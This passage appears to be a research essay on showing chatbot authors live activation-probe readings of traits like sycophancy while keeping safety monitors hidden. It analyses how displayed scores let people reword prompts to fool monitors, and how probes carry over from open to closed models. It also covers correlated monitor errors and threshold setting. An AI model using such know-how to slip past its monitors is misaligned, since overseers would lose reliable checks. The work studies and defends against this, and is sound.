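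Their argument is about models, and it is weaker for monitors. A provider can easily retrain a probe, and because the probe runs on the provider's own computers, the new version replaces the old one for every user at once. The point about victims still applies, since the people harmed by a missed cyberattack never see the display. So does the point about interpretability, because a probe's list of weights doesn't show which prompts it will miss. Even so, publishing a monitor's design seems less dangerous than publishing a model, provided that the company keeps replacing the probe.

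Zingg and colleagues say that no simple rule works, including closing everything, and that a developer should consider the weights, the data and the training code separately. It might publish the weights and code but not the data. Or it might keep all three from the public but let a regulator or auditor inspect them privately and make unannounced checks that it is serving the model it promised. A provider could similarly publish a monitor's method and error rates but let only auditors see the current probe.

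### What open weights give away

Keeping a trait direction secret does little to protect it if the model's weights are open. Karny and colleagues have published the code for both their 2025 display and the 2026 version. They say the 2025 code works for open models in general and can be extended to other traits. Anyone who runs the code on Llama gets a sycophancy direction. If a company hosts Llama and guards it with a secret probe, an attacker can compute a rough substitute from the public weights.

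With a closed model he lacks the activations, so the substitute would have to come from another model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how well probes carry over between open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They ran the same neutral sentences through two models, A and B, and fitted a linear map, M, that converts B's activations into approximate activations for A. If w is A's probe and h is an activation from B, then the converted score is

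w·(Mh) = (Mᵀw)·h

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. So Mᵀw is a probe that works directly on B. (The full map also adds a constant, which shifts every score equally.) Sadeghi and Becker then measured how much of the performance survived:

share kept = (R_carried − 0.5) / (R_own − 0.5)

R is the probe's sorting score, where chance is 0.5. The carried probes kept between 81 and 91 per cent of the margin above chance that B's own probe achieved, a surprisingly close match for models of different sizes from different companies. If B's own probe scored 0.90, a carried probe that kept 85 per cent of that margin would score 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.84.

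Directions used to change a model's behaviour generally carried over less well, though most of those comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found uneven results even between two Gemma models. Directions taken from the smaller model to change the language of replies worked well in the larger model for some languages and poorly for others.

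None of this lets an outsider read a closed model, because fitting the map requires activations from both models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that different models agree approximately up to a rotation, but finding that rotation also requires access to both. Sadeghi and Becker's probes were for truthfulness and sentiment, and probes for toxicity or deception may transfer less well.

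It is harder to rule out an attack developed on an open model such as Llama. If a closed model represents sycophancy in a similar way, a rewording that lowers the reading on Llama without changing its behaviour might do the same on the closed model. Zingg and colleagues report that attacks developed with full access to one model sometimes work on others, even unrelated ones. Those attacks targeted the models themselves and not a hidden probe, so they are only suggestive. Someone trying this on a closed model could check whether the rewording had carried over if the live reading were displayed, but would otherwise have to guess.

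Some defences, including the probe from Khatri and colleagues, depend on attackers being unable to inspect the model's activations. Yet they built the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations anyone can inspect, and left tests of its resistance to attack for future work. The assumption is sounder for a closed model, but it still depends on keeping the weights secret. That secrecy is hard to restore after a leak, because the provider could replace the weights only by training a new model.

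### What secrecy costs

Keeping a monitor secret from attackers also hides it from outside researchers who might find its flaws. Cooney and colleagues could find the threshold error in the Goldowsky-Dill deception probe because its developers had released the code. The same mistake in a private monitor could easily have gone unnoticed. Hall and colleagues describe a compromise that security researchers use for publishing flaws like this, in which whoever finds the flaw tells the developer privately and publishes it after a delay, to allow time for a fix. But outsiders can't find flaws to report unless they can examine the monitor.

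Secrecy is also hard on people the monitor flags by mistake, who will usually outnumber the attackers. Suppose a provider receives a million short prompts a day, of which 100 ask for help with a cyberattack. At the error rates of Google's selected probe, the monitor would catch about 91 of the attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so nearly 99% of its flags would be wrong. Passing the flagged prompts to a language model would clear many but not all of them, and some of the rest would come from people who defend computers for a living.

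Khatri and colleagues warn that probes may flag certain topics or styles of language more than others, and that without transparency a provider could use probes to filter far too much. A person flagged for her dialect can't show this if she doesn't know that a monitor was involved. She doesn't need her score to contest the decision, but it would help her a good deal to learn the flag's category and to have a person read the prompt.

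If the provider hides every reading, ordinary users also lose a way to notice changes in the model. Karny and colleagues point out that when a model's disposition shifts but its tone stays the same, the user gets no sign of the change. In their 2026 study, people without a display grew more confident but no more accurate, as measured by the display's own scores.

### When the provider controls the display

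Users who do see readings have to trust the company that calculates them. If the company understated sycophancy, as Karny and colleagues warn it could, people might trust the chatbot's answers too much. The researchers also worry that people may come to depend on the display and lose their own sense of how a chatbot behaves.

The provider could change the displayed score without falsifying a number. The MIT display shows each score as a percentage of the highest the developers could produce, so 0.8 appears as 50 per cent if that maximum was 1.6. If they had tried harder and reached 3.2, the same chatbot would get 25 per cent. Both calculations are correct, and a user who sees only the chart can't tell which maximum the provider used. The provider could also change the result through its choice of layer, judge and training examples.

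Anyone who has the direction and the scale can recalculate a reading from an open-weights model and catch a false one. Nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model, and Zingg and colleagues note that users can't even be sure they are getting the model the company advertises. An auditor with private access could check both the reading and the model. But Zingg and colleagues caution that official approval tends to inspire trust, which is a problem if the auditor couldn't verify what mattered. The display itself can raise the same problem, since seeing a chart may have made participants in the 2025 MIT study trust their chatbots more.

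If the display and the monitor share a direction, publishing it would let users check that their readings are genuine, but it would also give attackers a copy of the monitor to practise on.

### Labels like those on food

Karny and colleagues proposed in 2025 that all chatbot platforms disclose traits in a standard way, like a "nutritional label" that people could consult while they chat. They argue that if such labels became normal, people would learn to read them and might judge chatbots better over time. Pataranutaporn told MIT in July 2026 that these tools could become as common as food labels. A standard set by an outside body would also stop each company from choosing its own scale.

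But a gram of sugar is the same in every product and any competent laboratory can measure it, whereas Karny and colleagues say their 2026 directions apply only to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Activations also differ in size between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the average variance per dimension among texts with the same label was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Rescaling each model against its own extremes removes the difference in units, but one model's worst behavior may be far worse than another's, so the same percentage could mean different things.

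A food label also stays accurate during a meal because the food doesn't change while someone eats it. The static chart in the 2026 study was the closest thing to a label used in these studies, and for participant P146 it went out of date as soon as the conversation turned to retirement accounts.

A food manufacturer generally has to remove salt to lower the salt figure on its label, but the support chatbot's author may only have to reword her prompt to lower the figure on hers. If customers compared products by their labels, she would have a commercial reason to do so.

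It is also unclear whether a label would change anyone's choices. Participants in the 2025 study liked the chart but designed much the same chatbots as people without it. The chart's "toxic" reading never rose above zero. A reading that is always zero doesn't help people choose between chatbots, and some will take it as a guarantee.

A label could instead report what the chatbot does, such as how often it takes the user's side in a standard set of test conversations. An outside laboratory could run this test on any chatbot, including one built on a closed model, and the results would be comparable. The laboratory would have to keep changing the conversations, or authors would write their prompts to score well on the test.

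## How could a display be built without weakening the monitor?

A provider first has to decide whether to display the same score it uses to block people. Using one score for both carries the greatest risk, because an author who lowers the displayed score also makes her prompt less likely to trigger the monitor.

Separating the display from the monitor takes more than turning off blocking. Microsoft shows severity bands even for filters that no longer block anything, but it also feeds its content classifications into a system that looks for patterns of abuse on Azure OpenAI. A developer who edits her prompts until the bands read "safe" may also be weakening the signal that reaches that system.

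### Which traits to show

Providers have little reason to block most of the six traits that Karny and colleagues displayed in 2026. They chose sophistication and roboticness as matters of style, and empathy, toxicity, sycophancy and "romanticness" because they bear on users' psychological safety. If the chatbot's romantic score jumps when a user mentions feeling lonely, both the user and the chatbot's author should know. An author can also check such a score by reading replies, and a wrong score gives nobody access to anything dangerous.

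Users have fewer honest reasons to see a score for help with cyberattacks. Even a security professional whose work the monitor flags by mistake mainly needs to know which category it was flagged under and how to appeal, more than the score itself.

Another problem is that deception scores may not mean much. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also cites evidence that models represent different forms of deception differently. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson was instructed to protect the company, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about the 737 MAX's software problems. The standard probe scored a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe built to catch outright lies scored it as honest. A prompt author who saw a low "deception" score would probably take it to mean that the model was honest in every respect, which no current probe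 can establish.

It is harder to decide whether toxicity should be displayed or reserved for monitoring. Someone writing a prompt for an insult-comedy chatbot has a legitimate use for the score, but the provider may also want to block the worst cases. For a trait like this, the provider needs one signal to show prompt writers and a separate, hidden one for monitoring.

### The arithmetic of a held-out monitor

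Suppose the display and the monitor both measure the same behaviour, each with its own error:

display = B + E₁

monitor = B + E₂

B could be how toxic the chatbot's replies are. Assume that B and both errors follow bell curves with a variance of 1, and that the errors are independent of B. A prompt author writes 20 drafts and keeps the one with the lowest display score. The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. As in the earlier calculation, the lowest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so her reading falls by 2.64. Half of the score's variance comes from B, so B improves by half that amount, or 1.32.

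The fall in the monitor's score depends on ρ, the correlation between the two errors. The best prediction of the monitor's score from the display's is a straight line with a slope of (1 + ρ)/2, the covariance of the two scores divided by the display's variance. The monitor's score therefore falls by

2.64 × (1 + ρ)/2

| Correlation between errors | Fall in the monitor's score | Real improvement | False reassurance |
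|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| 1 (one signal for both) | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

If the display and the monitor use separate probes with independent errors, the monitor's score falls by exactly as much as the behaviour improves. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, 1.06 of the 2.38 fall in the score is false reassurance. That is four-fifths of the false reassurance a single shared signal would produce, so a second probe that makes mostly the same mistakes as the first adds little protection.

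The contrast is sharper for an attacker, whose drafts all ask for the same harmful thing, because B stays fixed and only the errors vary. Keeping the draft with the lowest display score out of 20 lowers that score by 1.87. It lowers the monitor's score by 1.87ρ, which is 1.49 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8 and zero if they are independent.

A provider can't find ρ just by comparing the two sets of scores, because two monitors that both track behaviour will agree to some extent even if their errors are independent. In this example, their scores correlate at 0.5 when the errors are independent and at 0.9 when the errors correlate at 0.8. To isolate the errors, the provider needs to know how the chatbot actually behaved in each case. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) separated these two sources of agreement for 24 language models looking for backdoors in code, and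 found no detectable benefit from combining models from different families.

### Do different monitors make different mistakes?

The easiest way to get a second signal is to train another probe on other data or at another layer, but Natarajan and colleagues' results from 2,000 deception probes suggest that this wouldn't help much. The choice of layer explained 2.7 per cent of the variation in performance on Gemma and 5.8 per cent on Llama, and the choice of factual statements explained less on both. Six probes meant for different kinds of deception, from evasion to forgery, produced scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. Presumably the probes sometimes agree because they are right. In another group the correlations were as low as about 0.5, so changing the instructions used in training may do more than changing the layer.

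Changing a probe's design can greatly change which attacks it misses. An early design from AlphaEvolve missed about 18 times as many published jailbreaks as the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini, but a third fewer rewritten attacks. These comparisons use rates for whole categories, so they don't show how many individual prompts would get past both probes.

The best direct evidence concerns a probe paired with a classifier that reads text. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break Anthropic's safeguards. The probe and a language-model classifier agreed less on how to rank these exchanges than two such classifiers did, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. The probe did almost as well as the better classifier, so extra errors alone are unlikely to explain the lower agreement. Combining the probe with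 that classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two classifiers. The team chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the better classifier.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a linear probe caught 31 per cent of harmful prompts that had been reworded, at a false alarm rate of about 4.5 per cent. A classifier working from a numerical summary of the text caught 33 per cent. A provider could therefore display one and keep the other hidden without losing much accuracy. The benefit of running both depends on how much their catches overlap. If their misses are independent, the pair catches 1 − 0.69 × 0.67, or 54 per cent, but if the probe catches nothing that the text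 classifier misses, the pair catches only 33 per cent. Both were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts, so a provider would have to measure the overlap on reworded ones.

Buying the second monitor from another company does not guarantee independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

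In all these comparisons, nobody was watching the scores and trying to lower them. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, came closer to testing a held-out probe under that pressure. They trained a small Gemma model to prefer replies that one probe rated as less toxic, and its share of toxic replies fell from 23 to 14 per cent. Afterwards, two held-out probes trained on other data still sorted toxic from harmless replies with a score of 0.938, where 0.5 is chance. But the probe used in training scored 0.977, so the model hadn't learned to fool it, and the experiment can't show how a held-out probe performs once the visible one has failed. It was also a single run, and it changed the model rather than the prompt.

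The most independent signal is probably a test of behaviour, in which the provider runs the chatbot through hidden conversations and a judge reads the replies. If extra punctuation in the prompt shifts the activations but doesn't change the replies, it can't affect the result. This argument rests on reasoning rather than a measured correlation. It also doesn't hold if the same language model judges both the test and the examples used to derive the trait direction, because the same errors will appear in both.

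### Choices about the screen itself

The remaining choices affect how useful the display is to an honest author and how much anyone can learn from it by trial and error.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands instead of percentages | Each draft reveals less, and tiny changes vanish | Small real improvements vanish too | Calculation and contest data, not trait displays |
| Readings on request or after a delay | Slower trial and error | Authors learn more slowly or forget to look | Reasoning |
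| A limit on repeated checks | Automated search becomes much harder | Careful authors run out, and cheats open second accounts | Calculation and reasoning |
| Warnings only for large changes | Fewer false alarms | Slow drift may go unnoticed | Arithmetic and reasoning |
| Advice in words | The author learns what to change | Advice may be generic or wrong | Design interviews, trials of comment warnings |
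| Verified access for researchers | Outsiders can find faults | Unknown researchers lose out, and accounts can leak | Reasoning and some company practice |
| Sample replies beside the score | The author can see when the score is wrong | More computing, and a few replies may mislead | Reasoning |

Karny and colleagues' 2025 display showed a chart only when users clicked its "Check Persona" button. But participants had to generate a new chart each time they submitted a new prompt, so the study can't show whether people would check less often if they had the choice. A longer delay, such as one set of readings a day, would hinder an optimizer far more than a button does.

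After every message, the 2026 MIT display highlighted the trait that had changed most, however small the change, so something was always highlighted. Setting a minimum size would fix that, but the provider would then have to choose a threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how quickly false alarms build up. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40.1 per cent chance of at least one. A display that checks six traits over ten messages makes 60 checks, which raises the chance to 95 per cent. Readings from one conversation are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be high enough to teach people to ignore the warnings.

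Gao also found that a good ranking score doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. In one test on a software agent, a monitor scored 0.922 at ranking risky attempts above safe ones, yet it caught none of 38 cases at a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms. Thresholds meant to allow 10 per cent false alarms produced between 18.7 and 20.0 per cent. A provider needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set any threshold that it can be 95 per cent sure will keep false alarms under 5 per cent. Those cases also need to resemble the conversations in which the warning will appear.

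A warning for large changes can also miss a gradual one. If sycophancy rises by 0.05 with each of 12 messages, it rises by 0.6 in total without a large change at any step. Comparing each reading with the one at the start of the conversation, as well as with the previous one, would catch this. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their own cues reflected only the latest change.

A display can give written advice without using the monitor's signal. *Farsight* (2024) describes an add-on for prompt-writing tools that compares a prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and shows one of three alert levels. Clicking the alert shows the related reports and a language model's suggestions of possible uses and harms. The design team first interviewed prompt writers, and none of the six without expertise in responsible AI had ever thought about harms while writing a prompt. The alert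 depends only on the prompt's text and public news, so figuring out how to lower it reveals nothing about the provider's probe. However, the alert is a crude guide because a harmless prompt can resemble a news story about a disaster.

One interviewee wanted the tool to revise the prompt automatically. That would be convenient, but if the software kept whichever revision lowered the reading, the provider would be giving every author a tool for optimizing prompts against the signal. Karny and colleagues (2025) suggest highlighting the words that influence a score. This would help an honest author more than almost anything else on the screen, but it would also reveal the most about how to change the score, so it is only reasonable for a signal that no monitor uses. Their other suggestion, a reminder to stop and think about what the prompt will do, reveals nothing about the signal.

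Verified access has some precedent. Goodfire let safety researchers apply for access to the concepts it had removed from Ember, and according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, Azure customers need approval to get annotations without blocking. Neither example shows that vetting keeps attackers out.

Sample replies probably offer the best trade-off of the options in the table. Several participants in the 2025 study said that ten minutes was too short to get to know their chatbot and improve it, and automatic samples would save them some of that time. The samples also reveal nothing the author couldn't learn by chatting with the bot. But they have to test for the trait, because a sycophantic chatbot's answer to "hello" will look fine.

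### Three settings

In a display for companion-chatbot builders, the main risk is that a well-meaning author believes a wrong reading. The support chatbot's author, for example, could see a band for sycophancy and, beneath it, the chatbot's replies to both versions of the family quarrel. If the chatbot takes the user's side in both, the display could suggest adding instructions to the prompt about when to disagree. All of this is based on reasoning.

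The weaker validation results for hallucination and sycophancy in 2025 give some experimental support for leaving traits out of the display. A provider should show a sycophancy band only after comparing the band with replies from the model it uses. The 2026 experiment favours a live display for people who chat with the companion, although it measured success against the display's own scores. Any monitor for serious danger, such as encouragement of self-harm, should read the conversations themselves and not display its scores.

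Developers on a business platform have deadlines, launch requirements and software that can test a thousand prompts overnight. The platform can show them fairly detailed readings to help them find faults, provided that no reading decides whether a product launches. A hidden test of behaviour should decide that, with a limited number of official attempts for each company rather than each account. After a failure, the platform could release a few of the conversations that went wrong to help the developer find the problem, then retire those conversations from the test.

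The mathematics of repeated testing supports the limit on attempts. The field notes on prompt optimizers, though few and hand-picked, support not basing the launch decision on any score available to an optimizer. The other recommendations rest on reasoning alone. The platform should also tell developers if the scores they see are used in its abuse monitoring.

A general chatbot with misuse monitoring should show users no misuse score, only the refusal, its category and a way to appeal, because some users are attackers and the provider can't tell which. The experiments in which attackers improved after richer feedback provide some support for this, but none of them showed attackers a live score.

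A system like Anthropic's would also need to hide whether a second check had happened. In its month-long trial, the system ran about 110 second checks for every refusal. If users could detect these checks, even from a short delay, they would learn that the probe's score had crossed its first threshold far more often than from refusals alone.

The provider can't simply display the text classifier's score and keep the probe secret, because Anthropic's final decision depends on both. The experiments favour using both for enforcement, so a display of style traits would need a third signal. Before launch, the provider should use reworded prompts to measure how strongly that signal's errors correlate with the monitor's. Even an empathy bar can give an attacker a rough guide to the hidden score if its errors correlate with those of the cyberattack probe.

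## How could one find out whether authors are gaming a display?

No published study appears to have shown prompt authors live activation scores and paid them to lower the scores. The two MIT studies had a display but offered no such reward. After the 2025 study, Karny and colleagues called for harder tasks, in which people must avoid a dangerous trait or meet a strict requirement.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with language models. One model wrote sentences to raise or lower a score computed from a model's activations, and saw the score after each sentence. The scale's 100 points covered all but the most extreme 2 per cent of ordinary sentences. By the twentieth turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score 24 points further in the requested direction than in control sessions,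 which displayed random numbers. The difference was 11 points for Qwen3.5-27B and roughly zero for three other models. Gemma and Qwen did about as well when the score came from a different model's activations, so they probably learned from the scores which sentences worked. Most of the scores did not correspond to any recognisable trait, so they could not be compared with behaviour.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) paid writers to fool a text classifier meant to detect injuries in stories, and showed them its scores live. The writers could submit a passage only if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it still described an injury. Each success took them 20 minutes on average, or 13 with an interface that gave more detailed feedback. This is some evidence that the extra detail helps people who are trying to fool a classifier.

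*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with prizes in which 839 people tried to make an AI email assistant send an unauthorised message. One of the defences was a probe on activations. Entrants learned whether a defence had caught each attempt, but not the defence's score. In the contest's main phase, about 19 per cent of detected attempts triggered the email tool, compared with 4 per cent of undetected ones. Getting past the defences seems to have made attacks less effective, although the comparison mixes levels with different models and defences. Every entrant got feedback, so one can't tell from the contest how much the feedback helped.

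### A template from Kenya

The best model for the missing experiment comes from outside chatbot research. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) built a phone app that paid Kenyans according to what an algorithm guessed about them from their phone use. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the person had a high income. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports 1,557 participants.

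The researchers randomly chose who saw the algorithm's rule. According to their online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), those people learned how much each call or text message would add to or subtract from their payment. They also got sliders to try different amounts, which is very close to a live display. Everyone else learned only what the algorithm was trying to guess. In control weeks, participants earned money without having to change anything. Nobody who had seen the rule for a guess later took part in the version that hid it, because they might have remembered the rule.

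Disclosing the rule made standard algorithms 17 per cent less accurate on average, compared with 6 per cent for algorithms that the researchers had trained to expect gaming. A similar experiment on a trait display could measure the risk of gaming, for which the case so far is mostly theoretical.

### The missing experiment

Participants would write a system prompt for a chatbot that comments on amateur poetry. The trait would be sycophancy, in the form of undeserved praise. It is harmless here, so a participant who finds a way round the score learns nothing dangerous. Sycophancy also has subtle forms, and a classifier is most likely to fail on these. In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), people trying to trick a hate-speech classifier succeeded with 18 per cent of threats but 46 per cent of entries expressing general animosity.

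Every author would write a first draft before hearing about a display. The researchers would then randomly assign each author to one of six groups, combining three display conditions (no display, three bands or exact numbers) with two goals. Half the authors would earn a bonus for building a good chatbot, as rated by independent judges, and half would earn the same bonus for getting the reading below a limit. Authors with a limit but no display would know that the limit exists but learn only at the end whether they had met it.

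The bonus matters because a volunteer with nothing to gain has little reason to revise. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of experiments on how people make decisions with AI, found that 36 of 97 papers stated a purpose for using incentives, mostly to make the task more realistic.

A seventh group could see a sham display, borrowed from Baldelli and colleagues' control sessions, with numbers unrelated to the prompt. If this group revised its prompts just as often but its true readings fell less, the other authors must have learned something from the accurate numbers.

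The chatbots would then answer a fixed set of requests for opinions on poems, once using each author's first draft of the prompt and once using the final draft. Judges would rate how flattering each reply was without knowing which draft or group it came from or what the display showed. Some of the poems have to be good, because otherwise a chatbot that criticized every poem harshly would look honest.

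Comparing a machine's score with human judgement in this way is an old idea. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) studied how an essay-grading program could go wrong. According to a bibliography from NCTE, an American association of English teachers, experts wrote essays to trick the program into giving scores that were too high or too low, and human readers graded the same essays.

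The main outcome for each author would be the gap between the fall in the reading and the fall in judged flattery:

G = (R₀ − R₁)/s_R − (B₀ − B₁)/s_B

R₀ and R₁ are the readings for the first and final drafts, and B₀ and B₁ are the judges' ratings. s_R and s_B are the standard deviations of the readings and ratings across everyone's first drafts, and dividing by them puts the two on the same scale. If an author's reading falls from 0.70 to 0.30 and s_R is 0.20, the reading has fallen by 2 standard deviations. If judged flattery falls from 6 to 5 out of 10 and s_B is 1.25, the rating has fallen by 0.8 standard deviations, so G is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.

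Because of the regressional effect, G will probably be above zero even for authors who never try to game the display. With a correlation of 0.8 between readings and ratings across first drafts, the same fall of 2 standard deviations would give a G of 0.4. The relevant result is therefore the difference in G between groups. If G is 0.4 for authors with a limit and no display, and 1.2 for those with a limit and exact numbers, showing the numbers has added 0.8 to the false reassurance.

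That still wouldn't show what authors intended. An author who only has to meet a limit gains nothing by keeping the flattery, so this design mostly measures careless gaming. To study deliberate gaming, researchers could pay another group for lowering the reading while the chatbot kept praising bad poems.

The second outcome is the accuracy of a held-out probe for the same trait, measured on first drafts and on final ones. The researchers could build this probe from differently worded examples. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that two directions built from different framings of one concept are far less aligned than two built from the same framing. The held-out probe would therefore be reasonably distinct from the displayed one, but the researchers would have to check that it still detected flattery.

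The displayed signal could become less accurate even if no one has gamed it. If every author ends up with a fairly honest chatbot, the final drafts will be more alike and harder to sort. Comparing the fall in accuracy with that for authors who had no display partly addresses this problem. The researchers should also report the false negative rate at a fixed threshold, since that is what a provider would notice.

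### How many people it would take

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with a two-sided 5 per cent test, the number of people in each group has to be about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent test and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Nobody knows how large the effect on G would be, but d = 0.36 is a reasonable guess because a display reduced people's errors by that much in Karny and colleagues' 2026 study.

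Researchers would also want to know whether the display does more harm when there is a limit to meet. Testing this means comparing two differences (the display's effect with a limit and its effect without one), which takes twice as many people in each group.

| Effect (d) | People per group to compare two groups | People per group to compare the display's effect under the two goals |
|---|---|---|
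| 0.20 | 392 | 785 |
| 0.36 | 121 | 242 |
| 0.50 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.63 | 40 | 79 |

Six groups of 121 come to 726 people, about three times as many as in the larger MIT study. The estimate of the held-out monitor's accuracy would still be imprecise. If the monitor scores 0.85 at telling 60 flattering chatbots from 60 honest ones, the margin of error is about ±0.07, so only a large drop would be detectable.

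The 2025 study's failure to find any effect of the display on participants' prompts is weak evidence against gaming, because the study had only 80 participants, who wrote fewer than two prompts each. It could reliably detect only effects of about 0.63 standard deviations or more, and would have detected an effect of 0.36 a little over a third of the time. Its results are compatible with the display changing the number of prompts people wrote by anything from a decrease of 0.38 standard deviations to an increase of 0.50, and that increase would be about half a prompt per person.

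### What to watch after launch

A provider can also look for gaming in its own records, although every sign has an innocent explanation.

If authors are gaming a display, readings may bunch just under the limit. With a limit of 0.30, a provider might see 400 prompts between 0.25 and 0.30 and only 90 between 0.30 and 0.35. Honest authors produce the same pattern, because they also stop revising once they pass. To distinguish gaming from honest revision, the provider can compare chatbots just under the limit with chatbots that got the same reading before the limit existed. If the newer ones flatter more, the reading has become a less accurate measure of flattery.

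Another sign is a long run of nearly identical resubmissions. These may come from someone trying to find the threshold, but also from curiosity, debugging or an automated test that resubmits the prompt whenever the developer's software changes. In *PatchLens* (2026), 32 people exploring one tool for looking inside a model ran 211 distinct prompts, while 29 people with another tool ran 27. Nobody was gaming anything, and the first tool just led people to try more prompts. The number of submissions is therefore less informative than the effect of the edits. The provider could generate replies for a sample of drafts and check whether the replies changed when the reading fell.

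Complaints may also rise while readings fall. That would be worrying, but it could just mean that the service has more users or a more visible complaint button. With sycophancy, people may also complain because the chatbot has stopped agreeing with them. The provider should count complaints per thousand conversations and separate complaints that the chatbot was rude from complaints that it gave undeserved praise.

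All three signs are easier to interpret if the provider first gives the display to a randomly chosen half of its authors. A new model or a wave of new users would affect both halves, so only a difference between them would be evidence that the display had an effect.

### From a good probe to a usable alarm

A large provider can't read everyone's drafts, so it would probably want its held-out probe to raise an alarm automatically. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao tested how far a good probe falls short of a usable alarm. The table shows results for monitors that combined activations with the text or history visible at the time. The ranking score is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one.

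| What the monitor had to detect or predict | Ranking score | Caught, aiming for 5% false alarms | Caught, aiming for 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent obeying planted instructions | 0.799 | 3% | 58%, but with 20% false alarms |
| An agent failing a task on a website | 0.871 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

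Gao had decided beforehand that a usable alarm should catch 80 per cent of bad cases at both settings, and none of the four monitors did. The first two still caught more than text-based monitors, so the activations were useful, but not enough to meet the requirement.

The website monitor failed because Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases to set its threshold. Suppose a provider sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. The threshold is too low if none of those cases falls in the top 5 per cent of all harmless scores, which happens with probability 0.95ᵐ. With 23 cases the probability is 31 per cent, and Gao's minimum of 59 is the smallest number that brings it below 5 per cent. For a prompt display, 20 drafts by one author should count as one case, because they aren't independent.

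A better ranking score doesn't always mean a better alarm. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to work best when false alarms are few, its ranking score fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it caught 81 per cent of refusals instead of 78 and raised fewer false alarms. This test was exploratory, and a version aimed at 5 per cent false alarms did worse than the original.

The third monitor raised false alarms at twice the intended rate because the test cases differed from those used to set the threshold. Gao did not test people who adapt to a monitor, but a display could cause the same mismatch by changing how people write prompts. A provider should therefore set its threshold using harmless prompts from authors who have been using the display, and recheck it as their habits change.

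### When to coarsen or withdraw a display

The provider should write down its criteria before launch, when it has less invested in the display. The case for replacing exact numbers with bands is clearest if G is larger with exact numbers. If bands also raise G among authors with a limit to meet, the provider should remove either the limit or the display. If G rises even among authors who only want a good chatbot, the display is misleading the people it was supposed to help, and the provider should withdraw it.

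A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough to justify keeping the exact numbers, because with 121 people in each group, the difference in G has a margin of error of about 0.25 standard deviations. The provider should decide how large a difference it could tolerate and keep the numbers only if the estimated difference plus its margin of error is below that.

A provider should also remove the display if it doesn't help anyone, since it would then carry a risk and have no benefit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read activations helped AI systems predict how another model would behave. None of the three tools improved on the transcript alone, because the cases where a tool helped were offset by others where it missed something or misled the predictor. The same kinds of tools did help in a different test on models with narrow extra training, and people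 may use them differently than AI systems do. A provider can test whether the display helps by giving one group of authors sample replies and another group sample replies plus the display, then comparing the quality of the two groups' chatbots.

After launch, the provider should regularly have judges rate flattery in a sample of chatbots with the same score. If chatbots that score 0.30 flatter more than chatbots with that score did at launch, the provider should stop showing the score until it has rebuilt it.

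The most serious result would be a held-out monitor having a higher false negative rate on prompts from authors with the display than on prompts from authors without it. The provider should then switch off the display immediately, even if it doesn't yet know whether anyone meant to evade the monitor. Authors will remember what they learned from the display, so the provider should also retrain the monitor on their prompts and measure its false negative rate again before showing anyone another reading.
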